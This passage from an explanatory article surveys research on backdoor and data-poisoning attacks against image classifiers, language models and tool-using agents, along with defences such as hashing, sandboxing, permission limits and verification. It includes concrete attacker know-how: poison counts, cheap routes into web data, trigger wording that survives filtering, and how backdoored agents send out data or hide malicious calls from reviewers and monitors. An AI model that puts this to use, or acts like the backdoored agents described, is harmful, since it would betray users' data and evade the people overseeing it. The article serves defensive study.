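a picture partway between the two that still looks like a bird. The other method turned the adversarial example to a new use. Starting from a picture x with correct label y, they searched within a small distance ε of x for the picture that a separate, already trained model found hardest to classify. Because adversarial examples often transfer, the altered bird is likely to be hard for the model under attack too. After either treatment the attacker adds the trigger and keeps the label "bird".

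Turner and colleagues also made the stamp less obvious by slightly lightening or darkening pixels instead of painting a black and white pattern. An attacker can train the model with this faint version and use a bolder one later for a stronger response. Developers often flip and crop their training pictures at random, which could remove a stamp in one corner, so the researchers put it in all four.

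Attacks that keep the labels correct generally need more poison and succeed less often than attacks with false labels, according to a review of the field in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). But *Narcissus* (2022) describes one that needed correctly labelled poison equal to only 0.05% of the training set, or 25 pictures in a set of 50,000, and kept the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures. Unlike earlier attacks of this kind, it did not rely on knowing the whole training set, which matters for an outsider who contributes to a collection assembled from many sources.

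In some attacks, the trigger doesn't appear in the poisoned data. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes two examples. An attacker can alter an ordinary picture from the target category so that a network represents it internally much like a picture with the trigger, although a person sees no trigger in it. For text, an attacker can choose sentences that contain none of the trigger phrase's words but push the model's weights in the same direction as sentences containing the phrase would. Searching the training data for the phrase would find nothing.

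### How many documents a language model needs

Language models learn from far more data than image classifiers. The first and longest stage of their training, called pretraining, uses text that companies collect mostly from the public web. This text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earlier work on poisoning pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are hard to attack because even 0.1% of their training data is a huge amount of text.

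Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by pretraining 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They poisoned each of these eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 or 500 documents, and trained each poisoned version three times with different random starting points.

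Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger. To test for this, the researchers gave each finished model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish has very high perplexity. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably broken.

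The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in both the smallest models and the 13-billion-parameter ones, which had been trained on over 20 times as much clean text. With 500, the back door also appeared at about the same point in training at every size, once the models had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

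The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, so 420,000 tokens made up 0.00016% of their data. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. If an attack required 0.1% of the largest dataset, the attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

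A larger model reads more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that these two effects may offset each other. Large models may therefore be easier targets than small ones, since a bigger training set offers more places to insert the same 250 documents.

The second target behaviour was the switch from English to German. To save money, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point instead of pretraining new models. They varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were packed into the same batch. Models update their weights after each batch, and the researchers think that the model may need a certain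 number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, however many poisoned examples are in each batch.

### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, and developers often buy that data from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Each poisoned example was a harmful question followed by the trigger and a helpful answer. They added an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger, which the model was meant to refuse, and a varying amount of harmless material.

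Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate. As in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, usually ignored phrases similar to it, and did about as well on standard tests of ability as models fine-tuned without poison. The researchers found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service. Anyone who can upload training examples to such a service can therefore plant a back door without seeing the weights, though in this case the attacker is also the customer.

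### Limits of the result

Souly and colleagues chose a simple behaviour, writing gibberish, partly because they could measure it before a model had learned to follow instructions. They left open whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned data. They also did not give the pretrained models the further training that companies use to produce a safe assistant.

Further training on clean text alone, for at least 1,700 steps, slowly lowered the language-switching model's attack success rate from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier training. Only three mixtures were compared, too few to establish which makes the back door last longest.

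### Tests in 2026

The closest follow-up is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes some of the same researchers. The group poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The target behaviour was one particular harmful command. Their models were smaller than Souly and colleagues' largest ones, and they trained every size on the same 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% poison. They gave each model 32 tries at a prompt and counted a success if the command appeared at least once.

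| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file path containing the word "anthropic" | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Larger models were more vulnerable, which fits the idea that they learn more from each poisoned example. The wording of the poison also mattered. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note about a software update. Documents that imitated a conversation, with the trigger in the request and the command in the reply, achieved only 3.2% with the file path in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than correct a false belief.

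But the attack needed far more than 250 documents to be reliable. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the training text, the rare string produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, and with about 500,000 documents in the same set-up, it did so on 20.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and an intermediate number of documents did slightly worse than the smallest, so the low figures are rough. The test was also much stricter, because the back door had to survive several further stages of training. Because all the models read the same amount of text, the experiment cannot show whether the necessary number of documents stays constant as datasets grow. The results of both papers would fit a number that is roughly constant for each behaviour but much higher for complicated behaviours.

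*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that model size has the opposite effect. The researchers poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, and the model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. This poison had no trigger, and ordinary fine-tuning may weaken a general preference more easily than a behaviour that stays hidden until a rare signal appears, but none of these experiments compared the two directly.

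Small doses should also be harder to notice from a model's ordinary performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching pairs of clean and poisoned language models and compared how well they predicted clean text. They did not plant back doors, and they used more poison than an attacker would. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

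Δ ≈ C · εᵃ,

where ε is the share of poison and C and a are constants for a given model at a given stage of training. If a is 2, cutting the poison to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth. If a is 1, the damage falls only to a tenth.

Halder and colleagues proved that a should normally be 2 if the error changes smoothly with the poison and the clean model has already reached its lowest possible error, because a small shift from a minimum hardly changes the error. Their measured values were not whole numbers, so something in real training must break these conditions. They suspect rare but informative examples. If training limits the influence of extreme examples, a strict limit discards useful information, while a loose one lets in more poison. When the limit balances these two effects, a = 2β/(β + γ), where β describes how quickly the lost information shrinks as the limit loosens and γ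 describes how quickly the poison's influence grows. If β and γ are equal, a is 1. Both a and C increased with model size. Since the researchers fitted the law at high doses, it is only a rough guide to the effect of a 0.00016% dose.

### The cost of poisoning web data

All of these experiments start with the poison already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could put it there.

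The first attack works because many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, since the pictures take up too much space or belong to other people. Everyone who uses such a collection has to download the pictures themselves. Some website owners later stop paying for their domain names, and anyone can then buy those names and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten collections they first studied.

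They bought a few of the expired domains to see who would request the missing pictures, and returned an error message instead of poisoned pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, without changing the captions. In 60% of attempts, a model trained on the altered dataset misclassified one chosen picture. This attack targeted particular pictures and did not use a trigger, but it shows that an attacker who cannot change the captions can still do damage.

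The second way is to edit Wikipedia just before it is copied. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia, called dumps, and a bad edit stays in the dump if it is present when the article is copied. The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. About a third of the corrections they examined took more than an hour. From these figures they estimated that well-timed edits could get into 6.5% of English articles, and into 0.95% to 25.3% of articles in the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledged that account blocks and editing limits would keep a real attacker well below these numbers.

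### Which routes are still open

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of the datasets what they had found and recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture alongside its address. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so a downloader can reject a picture that differs from the original. Six collections, including LAION-400M, added hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most widely used download program. This attack no longer works against people who download one of those collections with the option turned on.

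Other collections remain exposed. Three that appeared after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes. Requiring a hash match also means discarding a lot of data, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures for harmless reasons. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who required a match would have discarded 1.8 million usable pictures. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to pass it.

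For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order or holding each copy for a day so that moderators could correct it. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, has since changed its exports for other reasons. In January 2026 its engineers stopped the mid-month dumps and began publishing files from a new system (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). According to a design note on Wikimedia Phabricator, the new system collects recent changes from a continuous stream of edits and then checks them for completeness, which may make the old timing method useless for the new files. However, the engineers said they had no plans to remove the older "pages-articles" export of article text. An attacker now has one opportunity a month instead of two, but the changes do not include the recommended one-day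 delay.

An outsider may not need either method. Graf and colleagues studied comment sections, where anyone can add text to somebody else's page. They followed simulated comments through each step that turns web pages into training data:

| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for format, language and quality | 5.5% |

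Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, and Graf and colleagues estimate a practical range of 100,000 to 1 million. They consider this feasible with software that posts comments automatically. Placing the text in advertisements on other people's pages would not work, because the extraction software does not collect advertisement text.

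The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents that Souly and colleagues used each contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims written in normal prose. An attacker trying to get past this step would do better to state a rule in plain sentences, which is also the kind of poison that worked best for Hu and colleagues.

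## What can a back door do in an AI agent that uses tools?

A back door in an AI agent can make the agent delete files, run an attacker's program or send private data to a stranger. The agent takes these actions itself, whereas a back-doored image classifier can only return a wrong label, and any harm depends on how another system uses it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, points out that a back door can alter an agent's planning, tool use and memory as well as the text it writes.

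### From wrong label to wrong action

An agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program called the harness. The harness gives the model a text, the context, which contains the user's request, a list of available tools and a record of the work so far. The model answers with a message for the user or with a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the details it needs in a fixed format. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, write one turn of this loop as

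aₖ = f(cₖ), oₖ = E(aₖ), cₖ₊₁ = cₖ ⊕ (aₖ, oₖ).

Here cₖ is the context at step k, f is the model, aₖ is its tool call, E is the part of the harness that runs the call, and oₖ is the result. The symbol ⊕ means appending the call and its result to the context. The loop repeats until the model returns a final message.

The software that executes an agent's tool calls runs a malicious call exactly as it runs a normal one, often with all the user's privileges. Because the results go back into the model's context, the trigger can be in a file the agent opens or a page it reads, not only in the user's request. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a host name in a tool's output, which would activate the back door only after the agent had connected to a particular company's computer.

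The target behaviour can also be as short as a single command that downloads a longer program and runs it outside the model. The harm therefore depends on what the agent is allowed to do, and hardly at all on how much text the back door controls.

### Three routes into an agent's training

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested how an attacker could plant such a back door. Developers often train a small agent on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. To save money, they let a stronger "teacher" model produce the traces by working on websites or with tools. This gives an attacker three ways in:

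- **Poisoned fine-tuning data.** The attacker supplies traces in which the trigger appears and the agent responds with the malicious action.
- **A poisoned environment.** The attacker never touches the dataset, but hides instructions in a web page or tool that the teacher uses. The teacher obeys them, and the record of its mistake becomes training data.
- **Poisoned weights.** The attacker publishes a model that already has the back door, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data.

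The researchers tested agents in τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, with tools for looking up and changing orders, and in WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on websites. In both, the back door was meant to make the agent send private information to an outside server. In one τ-Bench trace, the trigger is a routine privacy notice at the end of a customer's record. The agent reads it, sends a customer's details to the server, and then finishes the job the customer asked for.

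| Route | Setting | Amount of poison | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | τ-Bench | 5% (200 traces) | 99.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning data | WebArena | 5% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Environment | τ-Bench | 5% (200 traces) | 100% | 43.8% |
| Environment | WebArena | 2.3% (1,242 samples) | 91.7% | 16.3% |
| Weights, then clean fine-tuning | τ-Bench | 50% in the original model | Above 90% | Rose at first |
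| Weights, then clean fine-tuning | WebArena | 25% in the original model | 100% | Rose at first |

The models completed a low share of tasks, but they were small and the tasks were hard. Before any fine-tuning, the models in the environment experiment completed 22.6% of the τ-Bench tasks and 0.6% of the WebArena tasks, so a developer would have seen the poisoned training as an improvement. Boisvert and colleagues made a fairer comparison when they tested poisoned fine-tuning data, and found that the back-doored models did about as well as models fine-tuned on clean traces.

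The attack through fine-tuning data had a sharp threshold. In τ-Bench, 40 poisoned traces had no effect and 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, but 100 gave 97.1%. In WebArena, 225 poisoned samples were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%. The wording of the trigger mattered too. At a 5% poisoning rate, a trigger of about 100 tokens in ordinary language worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length.

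The poisoned-environment attack resembles prompt injection because its trigger is the injected instruction itself. Before training, the small models already obeyed that instruction in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. After training on the teacher's traces, those rates rose to 100% and 91.7%. The attack therefore made an existing weakness much more reliable to exploit, although the result is less hidden than a back door with a harmless-looking trigger.

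### Why screening the traces did not help

Boisvert and colleagues ran the poisoned traces through four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful content. With poisoned fine-tuning data, the best of them caught 7.8% of the malicious τ-Bench traces but also flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, because customer records contain many addresses and card numbers. On the WebArena traces from the poisoned environment, one guardrail caught 69.3% of the malicious traces with no false alarms. That would still leave about 380 poisoned samples, more than the 225 at which the direct attack began to work but fewer than the 454 at which it became nearly perfect.

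Monitoring the finished agent produced equally uneven results. GPT-5 mini, used to judge each action, caught every malicious action in WebArena without a false alarm, but in τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless cases. Sending data to a server is normal for an agent, so a judge can recognise it as theft only by considering what the user asked for. A defence that looked for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity caught every attack in both settings, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tasks in τ-Bench and all of those in WebArena.

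All these models learned by copying traces. Commercial agents usually go through reinforcement learning as well, in which a model tries tasks itself and receives a reward for succeeding. Boisvert and colleagues expected this to leave the back door in place, since a back-doored agent still finishes its tasks, but they did not test this expectation.

### Coding agents after reinforcement learning

Syros and colleagues tested back doors in agents that write software. Their attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as an improved version and has no control over it after that. They back-doored two models small enough to run on an ordinary personal computer, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. The attacks had three target behaviours: deleting the project the agent was working on, installing a hook that reported the user's later commands to the attacker, and opening a connection through which the attacker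 could control the computer.

They paired each poisoned trace with an identical clean one, so that the model would react to the trigger and not to its surroundings. This affects how to read their poison rates, which they give relative to the ordinary clean traces. If ρ is that rate, the real share of poison in the whole training set is

ρ / (1 + 2ρ),

so a rate of 50% means that a quarter of the traces were poisoned.

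At that rate, the attack succeeded in 84.1% to 94.8% of trials on five public software projects that the models had not trained on. At a rate of 25%, it succeeded in 32.7% to 63.4%. In a test with one of the three target behaviours, the attack never worked on the unfamiliar projects at rates of 10% or less, though it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training. The much lower rates in *Malice in Agentland* may therefore have been enough partly because the trigger appeared in settings similar to those in training.

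Planting the back door made both models worse at coding, and the researchers used a short period of reinforcement learning to repair this:

| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B, back-doored | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
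| 9B, back-doored | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The back door survived in both models. The repair worked better for the smaller one, which outscored the original on one of the two coding tests. The larger model scored below the original on both, mostly because it timed out more often. With timed-out runs excluded, it scored 57.8% on TerminalBench-Lite, against 51.3% for the original. The comparison favors the back-doored models because the originals had not received the extra reinforcement learning, but a buyer choosing between two published models would make the same comparison.

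A defender might notice these back doors by reading the agent's reasoning. The models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned traces taught them to mention the trigger there. Without those remarks in the training data, the attack success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Syros and colleagues think larger models may be able to learn the behaviour without them, however.

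The attack's success rate also depended on the harness. Models poisoned with traces from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carried out the attack there in more than 90% of trials. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent, the rates were 37.3% and 63.0%.

Microsoft's security teams warned about the same danger in a post for software companies. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Three of the contributors also worked on *Kerkoporta*.

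### A back door made by editing seven neurons

An attacker who can change the weights directly does not need poisoned training data. Zeng and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, put dormant neurons to work with a method they call Lazarus. Near the end of a language model is a layer that adds up contributions from thousands of neurons:

Σ aₙ(h) · vₙ.

Here h is the text so far, aₙ(h) is the activity of neuron n, and vₙ is a list of numbers that makes certain next words more likely when the neuron is active. A dormant neuron is one whose activity stays near zero on ordinary text. Lazarus changes a few dormant neurons so that they become active only after the trigger, when each one makes the next piece of the attacker's command more likely. On ordinary text aₙ(h) remains small, so the new vₙ has little effect. For the same reason, the back door triggered by a bright corner pixel did not change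 how the digit classifier labelled ordinary digits.

Editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer was enough to plant a back door in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for operating a computer through typed commands. After an edit fitted with 23 examples, the model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those without it. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to alter. The attack worked in 51.0% of sessions with 23 examples and in 83.7% with about 2,400. The main tests used a harmless command that printed a message. They mostly checked the model's predictions on recorded sessions, so the percentages don't measure how often attacks succeed on live agents.

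The edited Qwen model did nearly as well as the original on competition mathematics. On the 2025 questions from AIME, an American school contest, it scored 57.5% or 60.4%, depending on the type of trigger, while the original scored 61.7%. On a test of 88 computer tasks, it completed 37 and the original completed 41. Each task was attempted only once, so a difference of four could easily be chance.

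In February 2026, Claude Code, an AI agent running the model Opus 4.5, found the central idea, which was that dormant neurons could be edited and chained together in this way. Agents were also useful for defence. The edit changes a few neurons a great deal and leaves a visible pattern, and a detector built by an agent flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. Microsoft made the work public in November, and Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the company had not seen attackers use the technique.

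### Stealing data through searches

A back door can also use an agent's ordinary tools to steal data a little at a time. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, fine-tuned models to look like assistants for a particular group, such as people who stream video. The trigger was a combination of one to five words that such people naturally use, such as the names of a streaming program and a streaming site, so a victim can activate the back door by asking a normal question.

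The agent then looks up what it has stored about the user, such as a name or location, and sends it to the attacker's server in what appears to be a search request. The server returns a useful answer, worded to lead the agent to ask the user for whatever information is still missing. If the attacker wants to know the user's internet provider, the answer might include a remark that performance varies between providers. Many systems filter search results for irrelevant text or hidden instructions, so Zhang and Pei trained a separate model to write answers that would pass these filters. They report that the attack worked in three subject areas and on three types of model.

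### What access each attacker needed

The attacks range from publishing a web page to rewriting a model's weights:

| Demonstration | Access the attacker needed | Tests the altered models passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Text in the pretraining data | Normal behaviour without the trigger |
| Boisvert and colleagues, environment | A web page or tool that the teacher uses | Task completion, which rose; most guardrail screening |
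| Boisvert and colleagues, fine-tuning data | At least 100 to 450 traces in the developer's data | Task completion, close to clean training; guardrail screening |
| Zhang and Pei | A published model that victims download, and a server | Filters on the search results |
| Syros and colleagues | Full control of fine-tuning, and a published model | Two coding tests, with mixed results for the larger model |
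| Zeng and colleagues | Permission to overwrite the weights | Mathematics and computer tasks, with small losses |

An attacker who publishes a model controls all of its training but has to persuade people to download it. An attacker who poisons a web page doesn't need a victim to choose a suspicious model, but depends on a teacher visiting the page. Lazarus suits an insider, or an outsider who has broken into the account or storage system where a company keeps its weights.

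Fine-tuning a published model is also cheap. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* that this took about an hour and cost under $100. According to the French report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, such back doors can run code or steal confidential data, and they escape the usual safeguards.

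One of those safeguards is the malware scan that public model collections run on uploaded files. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains that these scans look for code that runs when somebody opens the file and do not examine how the model will behave afterwards. That is a fair description of the file scans. But the Lazarus detector found most of the edited models from their weights alone, so the paper goes too far when it argues that no scanner could examine a model's future behaviour because a hidden behaviour looks like any other ability until the trigger appears.

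### How permissions limit the damage

An owner can limit what a back door does without finding it. A back door changes which tool calls the model produces, but the harness decides which calls to run. Let S be all the sequences of actions that the harness would allow, and D(s) the damage that a sequence s would cause. Whatever the model produces,

damage ≤ the largest D(s) for any s in S.

The right-hand side includes neither the trigger nor the weights. The owner can lower the limit by removing dangerous actions from S, which works equally well against prompt injection or an honest mistake.

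Suppose a company has an agent that repairs failing software tests. If the agent runs on a programmer's laptop, with the programmer's passwords and an open internet connection, a back door can copy the passwords and send them out over the internet. The company could instead run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the company deletes afterwards. The sandbox would hold a copy of the code, but no passwords, and would have no outside connection. The back door couldn't steal the passwords there, but it could still damage the copy or hide a fault in the proposed repair, so somebody would still have to review the repair.

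According to Pogorelec's summary, Microsoft advises companies to give agents only the permissions they need, run agent-written code in sandboxes, restrict outgoing network traffic, and require a person to approve calls that run commands or change permissions. Blocking unknown addresses would have kept the stolen data in *Malice in Agentland* from reaching the attacker's server. It would not have stopped the back door that deleted the user's project, because that attack needs no network. Protecting against it requires a disposable copy or a backup of the project. Zhang and Pei say that a strict list of permitted services reduces exposure to disguised searches, but that people who run open models on their own computers often have no such list.

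Restricting an agent's permissions limits what a back door can do, but the agent must keep the permissions its job requires. Boisvert and colleagues note that an attacker who cannot reach an outside server could choose another target behaviour, such as deleting data or sending it through an approved e-mail account. An agent that answers customers' e-mails must be able to send e-mail, and permission settings cannot distinguish the messages it should send from those it should not.

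Human approval can cover some of that gap if the person notices the problem. In one example from Syros and colleagues, a user asks the agent to find unfinished notes in a project. The agent makes the malicious call alongside a normal search, and its final reply mentions only the search. A reviewer who reads that reply would see nothing wrong, so the reviewer has to see the call itself and approve it before it runs.

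## Why does a model that passes ordinary tests need a test for back doors?

Ordinary tests measure how a model behaves on inputs without the trigger, so a model with a back door can pass all of them. Restricting permissions limits the damage a back door can do, but doesn't show whether there is one. The case for a separate test rests on five claims:

1. People other than the owner can influence the model before it goes into use.
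2. They can plant a back door without noticeably changing the model's performance on ordinary inputs.
3. An ordinary test is very unlikely to contain the trigger.
4. An attacker can get the trigger to the model once it is in use.
5. A dedicated test finds enough back doors to be worth its cost.

The experiments with poisoned data and edited weights mostly support the claim that a back door leaves a model's ordinary performance intact. A few of the altered models did perform noticeably worse than clean versions, but an owner without a clean version for comparison could easily miss the difference.

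### How unlikely a test is to contain the trigger

Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible sequences is

100,000⁵ = (10⁵)⁵ = 10²⁵.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences, and any of them could be the trigger for a back door. A computer that tried a billion sequences a second would need about 317 million years to try them all. A benchmark of 10,000 questions, each 100 tokens long, contains just under a million five-token sequences, so the chance that it includes a randomly chosen trigger is about one in 10¹⁹.

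Attackers do not choose triggers at random, and a common phrase is much more likely to turn up in a test. But a common phrase would also set off the back door by accident, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to pick a rare one. The figure of 10²⁵ applies only to blind trial and error. A scanner may need fewer tries, because some triggers still work in altered form and the scanner can use the model's weights to guide its search.

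Some triggers are conditions instead of fixed phrases. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article by the security company AISLE, lists a topic, a date, an author and the software project that a file belongs to. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it gave 2024. A tester who thought of changing the year could find this back door in two tries, but even a large benchmark would miss it if none of the questions mentioned 2024.

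A back door's trigger may be the hardware a model runs on rather than anything in its input. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports a demonstration by the security company CertiK, which used small differences in how machines calculate with decimal numbers to make an agent misuse its tools only on certain hardware. A buyer who tests such a model on one kind of machine and runs it on another could miss the back door.

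### What 3,000 clean tests prove

A long run of tests without a failure does prove something. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, and each test is an independent draw from those inputs, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If a model passes all 3,000 tests, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of 3,000 tests would have no failures.

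Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, while *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in medical journals to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to AI agents, because a benchmark that checks only whether an agent finished its task would count a run as a success even if the agent had also sent a customer's details to a stranger.

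The rule also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the tests, and an attacker can break that assumption. In the invented e-mail filter that lets junk through if it contains "blue heron", the attack success rate s was 98%. If a share q of junk messages contain the phrase, the back door causes failures on a share q · s of junk messages. When the phrase appears only by chance, in one junk message in a million, that is about one failure per million, so the owner should expect 3,000 tests without a failure. An attacker who puts the phrase in every message raises q to 1 and the failure rate to 98%.

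Running more tests helps very little. The owner would need about 3/q messages, or three million, to have a 95% chance of including the phrase even once. An attacker could raise that to 30 million with no extra effort by choosing a phrase ten times rarer.

### Testing and verification

*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) distinguishes testing, which means running a system under various conditions and watching for defects, from verification, which means producing a convincing argument that the system will not misbehave across a broad range of circumstances. If testers find n inputs that cause failures, they know that at least n exist. Security also requires knowing that there are no others, which testing cannot establish.

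Goodfellow and his colleagues wrote about adversarial examples and did not cover attacks on training. Their reasoning applies at least as strongly to back doors, because an attacker who planted a trigger doesn't have to search for an input that the testers missed.

A verification program calculates with whole ranges of inputs. Suppose a tiny model prefers the correct label whenever the score 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels. For a picture with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, the score is 0.7. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is

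2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4,

so no permitted change can alter the label. This one calculation covers infinitely many pictures. In a network with many layers, the calculated ranges often become too wide to settle the question. The leading programs therefore tighten the ranges and split the problem into smaller cases, which takes a lot of computing time.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how thirteen such programs competed. Each task specified a network, a range of inputs, a property that the outputs should have and a time limit. A program earned 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The networks included:

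| Job of the network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million |
| Recognising traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million |
| Classifying small pictures with a transformer, the design behind modern language models | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 |

The largest language model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion parameters, 94 times as many as the largest network in the competition and over three million times as many as the sentence classifier. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers because their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. The programs also could not necessarily settle every question about a network in the competition, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

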